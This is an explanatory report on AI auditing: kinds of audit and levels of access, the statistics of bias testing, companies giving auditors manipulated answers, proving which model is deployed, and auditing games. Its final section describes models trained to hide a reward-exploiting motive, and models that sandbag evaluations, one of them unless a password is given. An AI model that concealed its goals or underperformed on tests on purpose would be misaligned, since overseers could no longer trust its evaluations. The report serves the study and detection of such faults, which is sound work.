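# Whether audits of AI systems work and can be carried out

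## What an AI audit is and what it is supposed to achieve

An AI audit is a structured assessment of an AI system, or of the company or public body behind it, against stated criteria, with a reported conclusion. The organisation being audited is called the auditee. Governments now require audits of some hiring software and of large online platforms, and a few have begun to require them of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

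Lawmakers took the idea of auditing AI from accounting. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022), English law first required financial audits in the mid-nineteenth century, to protect shareholders from company directors, when auditors had no organised profession and no common rules. AI auditing is in a rather similar state today. It also draws on social science, where researchers send employers identical job applications under different names and compare the replies. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, traces much of the confusion about AI audits to these two origins. Accountants take the word "audit" to mean a broad examination of compliance, while computer scientists take it to mean a narrow test of one hypothesis, such as whether a system favours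 men.

### Audits, evaluations, risk assessments and inspections

An employer might buy software that scores every job applicant's CV, with recruiters reading only the ones near the top. If the software puts forward 250 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 25% and 18%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so the ratio for women is 18/25, or 0.72.

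Measuring that number is an evaluation, which tests what a system can do or how it behaves without judging whether the result is acceptable. An audit also needs something to compare the number with, such as the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The standard vocabulary comes from *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In that vocabulary, the rule would be the audit criterion, the 0.72 would be evidence, the shortfall would be a finding, and the auditor's overall judgement, after weighing all the findings, would be the conclusion. ISO's definition of an audit also requires the process to be systematic, independent and documented.

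An internal risk assessment comes earlier, before anyone uses the ranking software. Its maker or buyer asks whom the software could harm and how to prevent that. There may be no fixed criterion to pass or fail, and nobody outside needs to see the results. A government inspection and a private audit both compare a system with rules, and ISO puts statutory and regulatory audits in the same category as audits by independent certifiers. They differ mainly in power. An inspector with legal powers can compel the employer to hand over applicant records and can punish a refusal, while a private auditor has only the access that a contract, a statute or the employer's goodwill provides.

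### Who audits, and what they look at

In a first-party audit, the auditee's own staff do the checking, in this case a testing team at the software's maker. In a second-party audit, a customer or business partner does it, as when the employer examines the product before buying it. In a third-party audit, an outside body independent of the auditee does it.

Writers on AI use these labels differently. Goodman and Trehu use "second-party" for a contractor that a company hires to audit the company itself, as does the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024). Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call the same contractor an internal auditor, because it has a contract with the company it audits. Under ISO's scheme, the contractor is a third party if it is independent and a first party if it acts on the company's behalf. Readers therefore learn very little from the label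 unless they also know who chose the auditor and who paid. The labels do capture a trade-off between access and credibility. Staff auditors can see everything and step in before release, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that outsiders tend not to find them credible and that their results are rarely shared outside the company.

Audits also differ in what they examine. A controls audit checks whether policies, records and procedures exist and whether people follow them. For the ranking software, the auditor would ask for the bias-testing policy, the test logs and the name of whoever signs off on updates. The Netherlands Court of Audit worked largely this way in 2022, when it examined nine government algorithms through documents, interviews and observation and found that only three met its requirements. In a behavioural audit, the auditor feeds inputs to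 the system and measures the outputs, in this case by submitting CVs to the ranking software and reading the rankings.

Passing one kind of audit is weak evidence about how the other would turn out. The software's maker might follow a written policy that requires testing for the wrong thing. Or the software might treat men and women alike today, while the company has no procedure for checking whether the next update changes that.

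How thorough a behavioural audit can be depends on the auditor's access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the following kinds of access, applied here to the ranking software.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name |
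| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the raw scores behind a ranking | See whether women cluster just below the cut-off |
| White-box | The full model, including its weights and internal activations | Look for an internal signal that stands in for sex, or search systematically for CVs that trigger unfair scores |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the maker's own test results | Check whether the software learned from past hires who were mostly men |

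*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs, since it yields concrete evidence about the particular system in use. Casper and colleagues argue that this minimum is not enough. An auditor cannot try every input and so has to guess where the faults lie. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the system's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The two papers are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. Companies have argued against deeper access. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" for checking performance than direct access to source code, a claim they call unsubstantiated.

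### The chain from audit to improvement

An audit helps the applicants whom the software wrongly ranks low only if four things happen in order. The audit must cover the right system, the auditor must find the fault and then report it truthfully, and somebody with power must act on the report.

An audit's coverage can fall short before any testing starts. The employer may argue that its software falls outside the legal definition, or the auditee may define the audit's scope narrowly. When Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit of itself in 2018, the auditors looked only at the United States, although the company's conduct elsewhere was drawing heavy criticism. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model and the software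 around it. An employer may therefore be ranking applicants with a different version from the one that passed the audit.

Whether an audit finds a fault depends on the auditor's access, method and skill. In the example, an auditor who compares only men with women would not learn whether the software marks down older applicants, or older women in particular, so a clean result on that test would not rule out these faults.

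An auditor who finds a fault may still soften it in the report, or describe it plainly to a reader who will hide it. ISO asks auditors to report accurately and to disclose serious obstacles and unresolved disagreements with the auditee. HireVue, a company that sells AI hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope. Goodman and Trehu report that anyone who wanted to read the result on HireVue's website first had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, so outsiders could not freely compare the auditors' findings with the advertising.

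Once an audit has reported its findings, somebody has to act on them. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) adopts a common definition of accountability, in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. An audit supplies the explanation but not the forum. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) likewise holds that accountability must include sanctions. The Facebook audit was candid and public but had no sanctions behind it. The auditors published an 89-page report in July 2020 that found "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them, and nothing obliged it to do even that. One campaigner called the recommendations, without action, "a road map without a vehicle". New York City's law on hiring software has a similar gap, because it makes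 employers publish audit results but does not make them stop using a biased tool.

Each step depends on the one before, so their success rates multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that audits cover 80% of faulty systems, that auditors find the fault in 80% of those, that they truthfully report 80% of the faults they find, and that somebody acts on 80% of the reports. Audits would then lead to fixes in about 41% of the faulty systems. If any one of these rates were zero, they would lead to none. Better tests would not help if no audit covered the system or if nobody had to act on the report.

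The one way around the chain is anticipation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company expecting outside review may invest in safeguards earlier and remove faults before the auditor can find them. This seems plausible, and if audits worked mainly by deterrence, their reports would list few faults, so counting findings would understate their effect. But deterrence still largely depends on the chain, because a company has little reason to prepare for an auditor who cannot find the fault, or for a report without consequences (except perhaps to protect its reputation).

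### When a weak audit does harm

On the account so far, a broken chain wastes money. Goodman and Trehu argue instead that a poor audit is meaningless at best and at worst excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce. They call it audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, when a company uses a weak or narrow audit to make its system look acceptable.

The argument is about false assurance, meaning a conclusion that a system or company complies when it does not. An employer that hears its ranking software has passed stops asking questions, regulators turn to other firms, and a rejected applicant who complains has to dispute the certificate as well as the company's account. Goodman and Trehu point to the privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires of companies when it settles cases with them. One that Google submitted suggested perfect compliance over a period when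 courts ruled against several of its services. Goodman and Trehu add that companies can end up meeting only the standard the auditor tests and going no further. Auditing a tool for fairness can also imply that the tool makes sense, when the theory behind it, such as the idea that software can read a candidate's character from a video, may be pseudoscience.

An audit can mislead even when nobody lies. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that an audit rules out fraud but auditors take on a more limited task. An honest, narrow audit of the ranking software could mislead in the same way if the finding in the report is "no disparity between men and women on this sample" and the software is advertised as "independently audited for bias" in the sales brochure. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software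 that interprets DNA evidence, repeats the warning that inadequate audits can lend bad systems credibility and hide their faults.

The examples show that companies obtain favourable assessments while problems persist, and that they advertise those assessments. They do not show that the assessments did harm, which would mean that things would have gone better without them. That depends on whether buyers, regulators and courts become less careful when they see a pass, and anecdotes cannot settle it. If a weak audit is merely useless, a government can sensibly start with a weak mandate and strengthen it later, but if it makes people stop looking for problems, the weak mandate may be worse than waiting. Goodman and Trehu still welcome audits, and want the law to specify who does the auditing, what is audited, why and how.

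### What counts as effective, and as feasible

An audit is effective if it leads to a measurable change in the system or in its use. For the ranking software, the impact ratio might rise from 0.72 to 0.85, or the employer might withdraw the product. The number of audits completed or reports published measures only activity. Because a competent audit of a sound system should change nothing, effectiveness is easier to judge across many audits than in one, by counting how many of the faulty systems improved. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with work by regulators, journalists, law firms and others, and found that only some led to the accountability outcomes that audits aim for.

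An audit is feasible if the auditor can get the necessary access, standards, skills and money, all of which can be scarce. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days on seven agreed questions. Goodman and Trehu found no agreed standards for AI auditing firms in 2022, and cited an estimate that only 10 to 20 firms were reputable. According to Verma and colleagues, developers often keep poor documentation and logs, so even a willing developer may have little to show an auditor. Auditors also need money for time and computing power, and they need more of it the more confident they want to be in the result. These resources can partly substitute for one another. In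 Goyal and colleagues' experiments, more data and computing power helped more than deeper access in estimating unfairness between groups, but access was decisive for catching a developer that had manipulated its answers.

Whether an audit is feasible and whether it is effective are separate questions. A document check that takes an afternoon is easy to carry out but may change nothing. A month-long examination with full access to the model might find every serious fault, but perhaps no company would agree to it.

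Even when a system improves after an audit, the audit may not be the cause. Suppose the ranking software's impact ratio rises from 0.72 to 0.85 in the year after its audit. The maker may have been retraining the software anyway, or a lawsuit against a competitor may have prompted changes across the industry. If auditors picked the product because it had scored unusually badly, and part of that bad score was chance, the next measurement would probably look better even without an audit. Companies that volunteer for audits may also already be inclined to fix things. A comparison group helps with all of these problems. If similar products that nobody audited rose from 0.73 to 0.82 over the same year, the audit's share of the gain is closer to 0.04 than 0.13. Assigning audits at random would improve the comparison further, but the makers of the unaudited products could still read the published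 report and fix the same fault.

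## What an auditor can infer from limited access, in statistical theory

An auditor with black-box access sees a sample of what a system does and has to infer the rest. How much they can infer depends on the size of the sample, how they chose the inputs, and whether the answers came from the system that the public uses. The arithmetic is simplest if the company answers every query honestly.

### How many people a bias test needs

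Suppose the CV-ranking software puts forward 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.8, exactly on the four-fifths line. Chance could easily have produced this gap of 10 percentage points, even though it looks large enough for an auditor to report. If the software really selected 45% of both groups, the gap between two random samples of 100 would have a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from zero) of √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or about 7 points. A 10-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, and chance would produce one at least that large about 16% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%, so this gap is not statistically significant.

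The opposite conclusion, that the software is fair, would be no better founded. If the true rates are 50% and 40%, a test on 100 people per group will come out significant only about 30% of the time. Statisticians call this probability the test's power, and they usually aim for 80%. The number of people the auditor then needs in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 385

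where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.1 is the gap to detect. Because the formula squares the gap, small gaps get expensive quickly. Telling 50% from 45% takes about 1,560 people per group. A large employer may have that many men and women among its applicants, but probably not that many older women applying for one kind of job.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption. If an auditor presumes that an employer's hiring software complies, and needs strong evidence to conclude otherwise, the employer does best by handing over few records, since a small sample rarely provides that evidence. If the auditor presumes a violation, the employer has a reason to supply as much data as it can. New York City's rules on hiring software require enough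 data to make the audit "statistically significant" but don't specify which presumption applies. Cen and Alur point out that a fair tool might never meet this requirement, because a statistically significant result can only be evidence against the starting assumption.

An auditor can get closer to confirming fairness by setting a tolerance for the gap between groups in advance and checking whether the whole margin of error falls within it. This also takes a lot of data. If the software selects exactly 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, the 95% margin of error on the gap is still about 14 points either way, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 770 people per group. Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm, as Cen and Alur warn. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons on a perfectly fair system, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one.

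### What a clean test record rules out

Selection is a common event, so a few hundred cases can say something useful about it. Safety audits often look for rare events instead. Suppose an auditor puts 3,000 independent test questions to a medical chatbot and gets no dangerous answers. If the chatbot's true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the chatbot fails no more than about once in 1,000 uses. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests.)

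If people use the chatbot a million times a day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 means 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number may well be lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to tell. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 uses, or 100 times a day, would pass all 3,000 about 74% of the time. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the auditor would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

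Even the weaker bound holds only if the auditor drew the test questions at random from the same mix that real users will send. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without some added assumption, and this calculation assumes random sampling. That assumption is rarely true, because there are no real uses to sample from before release, and some users will search for failures on purpose afterward. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the test, such as very long conversations, and the chatbot fails in 10% of those. At a million requests a day, that makes 1,000 failures a day that no number of short test questions would reveal. The tests also have to be independent. If an auditor writes 30 questions and rewords each one 100 times, the evidence may be closer to 30 tests than to 3,000.

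Results can get much worse when conditions change. Goyal and colleagues trained software to spot lies in language models' replies and scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With the most data and the deepest access, it averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie in its training examples but 0.67 on other kinds. These scores measure the lie detector's performance, not how often a chatbot fails, but an auditor who relied on the 0.99 would be badly overconfident about detecting other kinds of lies.

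### Getting more from each query

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, quote Norwegian regulators who could engage with only a "small fraction of the companies", and ask how few queries an audit could need. They measure fairness by demographic parity, here the difference between the shares of two groups that get the favourable decision. Estimating that difference to within ε by random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries. Ignoring a constant factor, that is 400 queries for an error of 5 percentage points and 10,000 for 1 point.

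An auditor can sometimes do much better by choosing each query based on the earlier answers, if they know what family of models the company uses. The auditor starts with every model in the family as a candidate and rules out those that disagree with the answers so far. They then choose the query that leaves the fewest further queries to make in the worst case. The auditor stops when all the remaining candidates have nearly the same fairness gap, since they can then estimate the gap without knowing which candidate is the company's model.

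The reduction in queries can be large for models that add up weighted features of an applicant and select everyone above a cut-off. For these models and well-behaved data, the number of queries grows with d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is the error. With ten features and an error of 1 point, this comes to about 46 queries instead of 10,000, again ignoring constants. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic method beats their procedure in the worst case. Finding the best next query is computationally intractable, so they also give a randomised version that is easier to compute and needs somewhat more queries.

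The stopping rule also helps if a company answers honestly during the audit and then switches to another model, perhaps a more profitable one. If the new model would give the same answers to the auditor's questions, asking them again would not expose the change. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples of random sampling, the auditor checks half of one group and estimates the gap accurately, but the company can still shift the gap by up to 50 points through its treatment of the other half. The adaptive audit limits such shifts because it ends only when every model that fits the answers is about equally fair. Yan and Zhang call such an audit manipulation-proof.

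It is doubtful whether this works outside simple models. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model could fit any pattern of decisions, no way of choosing queries beats random sampling. The auditor can learn nothing about one applicant from the answer about another, so only the number of people checked in each group matters. The fairness gap can lie anywhere from −1, where the software selects every woman and no men, to +1, where it does the reverse, a range of 2. Once the auditor has checked a share *a* of the men and a share *b* of the women, the company can still move the gap within a range of 2 − (*a* + *b*). For example, checking 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8.

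No real model can fit everything, but Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can fit any sample up to a certain size and still predict well elsewhere, as many large modern models can. They tested four types of model on three datasets (exam results, reoffending and income), auditing 10% of each. The more flexible the model, the more its fairness could change after the audit, and on the exam and income data the range came close to its maximum of 2. On the two larger datasets, the fairness of simple models could change very little.

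This is a rather extreme worst case. The models at the ends of the range in the proof decide by group membership alone for everyone the auditor did not check. Such a model would be useless for recruiting, and rejected applicants would probably notice. The range therefore measures what the audit evidence fails to rule out, not how a company is likely to behave. Still, if a regulator wants a certificate that stays valid after the audit, a modest number of queries is not enough for a flexible model.

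### When the auditor and the public get different answers

Everything so far assumes that the company answers the auditor honestly. It could instead give the auditor more favourable answers than it gives everyone else, which researchers call fairwashing. There is some evidence that audit data and live behaviour differ. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) cites inconsistencies in data that Meta supplied to academics, and critics' finding that Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during a study of it. Neither case proves an intention to deceive, since errors and routine updates also produce mismatches.

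*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives a more worrying example. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then deleted what those searches turned up instead of screening advertisements in general.

If the auditor's only source is an interface that the company runs, no number of queries will expose false answers that meet the legal threshold. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) gives a short proof. The auditor sees only the answers, and a set of answers that meets the standard looks the same whether or not an honest system produced it. If the true gap is 10 points and the answers show 2, extra queries reduce the sampling error around 2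 but do not move the estimate closer to 10.

The proof assumes that the company can recognise the auditor's queries and knows which measure the auditor will compute. Both assumptions are realistic when a law requires companies to build a special interface for auditors, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say of the EU's rules for online platforms. An auditor can avoid being recognised by testing the ordinary public service unannounced, at least until the company works out who is sending the queries. This is fairly easy with a chatbot, but hiring software that runs inside an employer's own systems has no public version to test.

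The natural remedy is evidence that the company does not control. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues have the auditor compare some of the answers with a second source, such as what ordinary users see on their screens. The match will be imperfect, so the auditor has to know how often an honest company would appear inconsistent. In their test on income data, the auditor guessed people's sex from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. An honest company would therefore produce about seven apparent contradictions in 127 cross-checks, and only a clear excess would count as evidence of manipulation. Using 127 of its 750 queries for these checks, the auditor detected manipulation 70% of the time. The error rate of the guesses must come from an independent source, such as a census, because a company that can influence that figure can pass off manipulation as noise.

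Alternatively, an auditor can collect cases with known correct answers and use them to check whether the company's answers are plausible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that these reference cases must stay private, because a company that knows them can always find answers that look both fair and honest. This need for secrecy conflicts with regulators' usual wish to publish their test methods so that companies know what is expected of them. Publishing the method but not the cases would be a reasonable compromise.

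Auditors can also benefit from hiding which queries count. In the protocol of Godinot and colleagues, the company first answers a large pool of cases. The auditor then uses a cryptographic technique to look up a random subset of the answers without revealing which ones. To pass dishonestly, the company would have to falsify answers across the whole pool, including some extra as a margin, which raises the risk of contradicting something the auditor already knows. If the auditor independently knows the truth about 20 cases that the company cannot identify, the chance of catching at least one lie is 64% when 5% of the answers are false and 88% when 10% are.

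On credit, reoffending and hate-speech data, the protocol often roughly doubled the estimated chance of detection. It helped little when one group was very small. In the hate-speech data, the smaller group made up about 8% of the pool, and the chance of detection stayed very low even when the auditor knew 50 answers in advance. The lookups take fractions of a second for pools of ordinary size.

### Proving which model the public uses

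All these methods look for signs of dishonesty in the answers. Another approach is to prove that customers get the same model the auditor tested. Most of the research concerns language models that companies sell through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. A provider can save money by secretly serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

Output text is weak evidence of which model wrote it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers trained to tell a full model's output from a compressed copy's were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Asking a model to identify itself did not distinguish the two either. The probabilities a model assigns to each word are better evidence, but many providers do not reveal them.

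With newer statistical tests, auditors can infer more from text alone. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports higher detection rates than earlier methods, including when the provider swaps models for only some requests, but the test covers only models whose weights are public. *API-TAIL* (2026) also accounts for honest providers running the same model with different settings, which can look like substitution. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so using this black-box test on a proprietary model requires white-box access.

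Cryptography can reduce how much an auditor has to trust the provider. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to a particular model without revealing the weights. It also records some of the calculations behind every reply. The auditor sends ordinary requests and identifies itself only after receiving the replies. It then picks replies at random, and the provider must prove that the calculations behind them are consistent with the model it committed to.

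Secure hardware is another option, which Cai and colleagues consider promising. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run both the audit and the public service inside a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read. The hardware signs a statement linking the model to its audit result, and users can check that their replies came from the same model. The developer's weights and the auditor's test questions stay secret.

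Generating 100,000 tokens (word fragments) with the prototype cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. The prototype also ran only a small language model in compressed form. Schnabl and colleagues expect that suitable graphics processors could bring the overhead down to about five times the normal cost. Everyone would also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware.

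If these methods became practical for everyday use, they would remove much of the worry about substitution. They would not improve the tests themselves, and 3,000 clean answers from a verified model would still be consistent with a failure rate of one in 1,000. They also would not rule out a single model that behaves differently under test. Goyal and colleagues mention that models are becoming "eval-aware", meaning that they can detect evaluations, and a model's fingerprint is the same whether or not it does so. The software around the model also matters, because an employer could run the audited ranking model but apply a different cut-off.

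### Which access supports which claim

Cen and Alur match each kind of access to the conclusions it can support.

| What the auditor examines | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the developer handled data carefully and whether some groups barely appear | How the finished system behaves |
| Training procedure | What the developer set the system to optimise | How the finished system behaves |
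| The model's structure, without its weights | Which parts the system has and how they connect | Whether it meets a precise rule |
| The finished model, from outside | How this system responds to the chosen inputs | The developer's reasons and practices |
| The finished model, with its weights | The same, plus what happens inside it | The developer's reasons and practices |

The same training data and methods can produce models that behave quite differently, so they leave much about a model's behavior uncertain. But examining them can reveal a problem early. Around 2017, Facebook began to give emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" in its news feed. Its own data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify or drop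 the weighting.

Cen and Alur argue for black-box access on the grounds that recruiters can misreport how they would judge an applicant, while black-box results "are guaranteed to be faithful" to an AI system's behaviour in practice. This claim is too strong, because it holds only if the auditor is querying the deployed system. Work on fairwashing puts that condition in doubt, and Cen and Alur themselves list manipulation among the remaining problems. Black-box evidence supports a claim about the system's public behaviour when the auditor can also show which system produced the answers.

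Much of Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access is that it helps auditors find rare and hidden faults. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small change to an input would push the system closest to failure, rather than guess, and can repeat this until the system fails. They note that researchers first developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models at the time, on an open model. An auditor with the weights can also retrain a copy of the model on a few examples, which sometimes brings back harmful abilities that the developer believed it had removed. This test matters most for models that customers can retrain or whose weights might leak.

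Inside access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to flatter the user's politics. With outside access, the auditor can only collect examples where it does not, but inside access lets them check whether the model's internal signals differ between users who say they are conservative and users who say they are liberal. Casper and colleagues argue that if a classifier cannot use these signals to tell the two groups apart, this is stronger evidence than any number of examples. This is not proof, however, because a better classifier might succeed.

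 They acknowledge that tools for interpreting models are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is an unsolved problem.

White-box evidence also has weaknesses. In the lie-detection experiments, deeper access sometimes made the detector worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies, possibly because it had learned the peculiarities of its training examples. An auditor who has a model's weights still has to know that the deployed system uses those weights, so white-box audits need proof of deployment as much as black-box audits do.

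How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. Queries are enough to estimate how often hiring software selects men and women, if the sample is large and the auditor can verify the source. No realistic number of queries alone is enough to show that a chatbot will almost never give dangerous advice. Access to the system's inner workings improves the search for such advice but doesn't make the result certain.

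### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies object that deeper access exposes their trade secrets. Cen and Alur take this objection seriously, and consider the training procedure perhaps the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial product. Black-box access also carries risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary API access to work out features of a model, extract training data or train imitations. Companies already accept some of this risk from every paying customer, and deeper access would increase it.

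The security objection is that stolen weights could help criminals as well as competitors. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can study the weights without taking a copy. A developer could let auditors run their own analyses remotely on its servers, or give them a mock model for preparing tests, which the developer would then run on the real one. For unrestricted access, auditors could work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, which already bind financial auditors, would add legal penalties. They add that employees may be a bigger leak risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

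These answers are good but incomplete. Some combinations of internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so a remote interface has to block certain requests, and the developer has an incentive to block too many. Casper and colleagues propose a process in which the developer can object to a request and someone else decides. They also say that designing an interface that is both secure and flexible enough is an open research problem.

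Cen and Alur have the stronger argument about the cost of routine checks, because one black-box test can cover many different products, still works when a model's design changes, and does not need staff who understand each system's internals. For rare failures, a directed search inside the model may be cheaper than millions of random queries. Access to documents and code also saves money, because an auditor who has the developer's settings does not have to spend weeks rediscovering them. A regulator with many companies to cover could reasonably run cheap outside tests on all of them and reserve inside access for the systems that could do the most damage.

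Casper and colleagues want every audit report to state what access the auditor had and what methods they used. This would give away very little, and without it a reader cannot tell whether "no failures found" came from 3,000 questions asked from outside or from a long search through the model itself.

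## Whether auditors find planted faults in controlled experiments

An auditor who examines a real AI system rarely learns what they missed. Researchers get around this with auditing games. They plant a fault by training a model to misbehave in a particular way, give the model to auditors who do not know what the fault is, and compare the auditors' answers with the truth.

To plant a fault, researchers usually train an existing language model further, either on sample conversations that display the fault or on invented documents that describe the model as having it. Many of these models reveal the fault as soon as somebody asks, so researchers often also train them not to reveal it.

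An auditing game can show whether auditors with certain tools find a known kind of fault, but not how common such faults are in real models, because the researchers decide how many of the game's models have one. It also tests only one step in the process from audit to improvement, because the researchers set the scope and access in advance and nobody has to act on the finding.

### The hidden motive that three of four teams found

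The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues planted a motive in a model rather than a single bad habit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). AI companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI system that scores the chatbot's answers. Marks and colleagues wrote documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to sending people to a doctor. They trained the model on these documents, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model was exploiting known errors in how reward models score, not just notice a single bias such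 as adding chocolate to recipes.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that tried found the motive. This is encouraging but imprecise, because if every team had the same chance of success, the result is consistent with any chance between about 20% and 99%. All the teams investigated the same faulty model, so the game could not measure false alarms.

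People can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI auditors can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that investigated the same model by chatting with it, searching its training data and reading its internal signals. The agent found the motive in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

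The training data largely revealed the motive to these agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that one of the winning tools, which breaks a model's internal signals into recognisable concepts, had worked only when its makers built it using the fake documents. An auditor of a real model cannot count on having such documents, since the fault may not come from any. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore built a tool that translates internal signals into ordinary sentences, and left the fake documents out of its training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that agents with this tool and no training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without the tool. The tool sometimes invents details, so auditors have to check its suggestions by other means.

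Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the fake study, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with all the data assumed that the fault came from the later stages of training and mostly looked there. The agents with only the early data often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost at once.

### Models that underperform on purpose

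Some safety plans require extra safeguards once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking. A model could avoid these safeguards by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on the tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to identify which were sandbagging.

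Two of the five models deliberately underperformed. Cedar imitated a much smaller model, including its mistakes, unless a secret password came before the question. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three did not deliberately underperform, but the red team had made them look odd. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded to look like a bigger one.

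The blue team had the models' weights and 160 person-hours, but in the first phase it could not retrain the models. It judged only Oak correctly, which is worse than random guessing would do on average. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models and at 25% for Cedar, which was sandbagging and which the team called "the only model that should be deployed".

Reading Cedar's answers did not help, because a weaker model would make the same kind of errors. The team also had probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal signals for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, but they also flagged the double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Detection depended heavily on how hard the red team tried. In a practice round with simpler models, reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly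 worked, although one sandbagger still went undetected.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. The team showed a model one correct worked answer to a test question and checked whether the model's scores jumped. Cedar's did, and the team raised its estimate for Cedar to 96%. It also cleared Maple. But it became less suspicious of Oak, which it had rightly suspected before, so it finished with two correct out of five. The team had run out of time to try the method on the hacking challenges, where later analysis suggests the method would have caught Oak.

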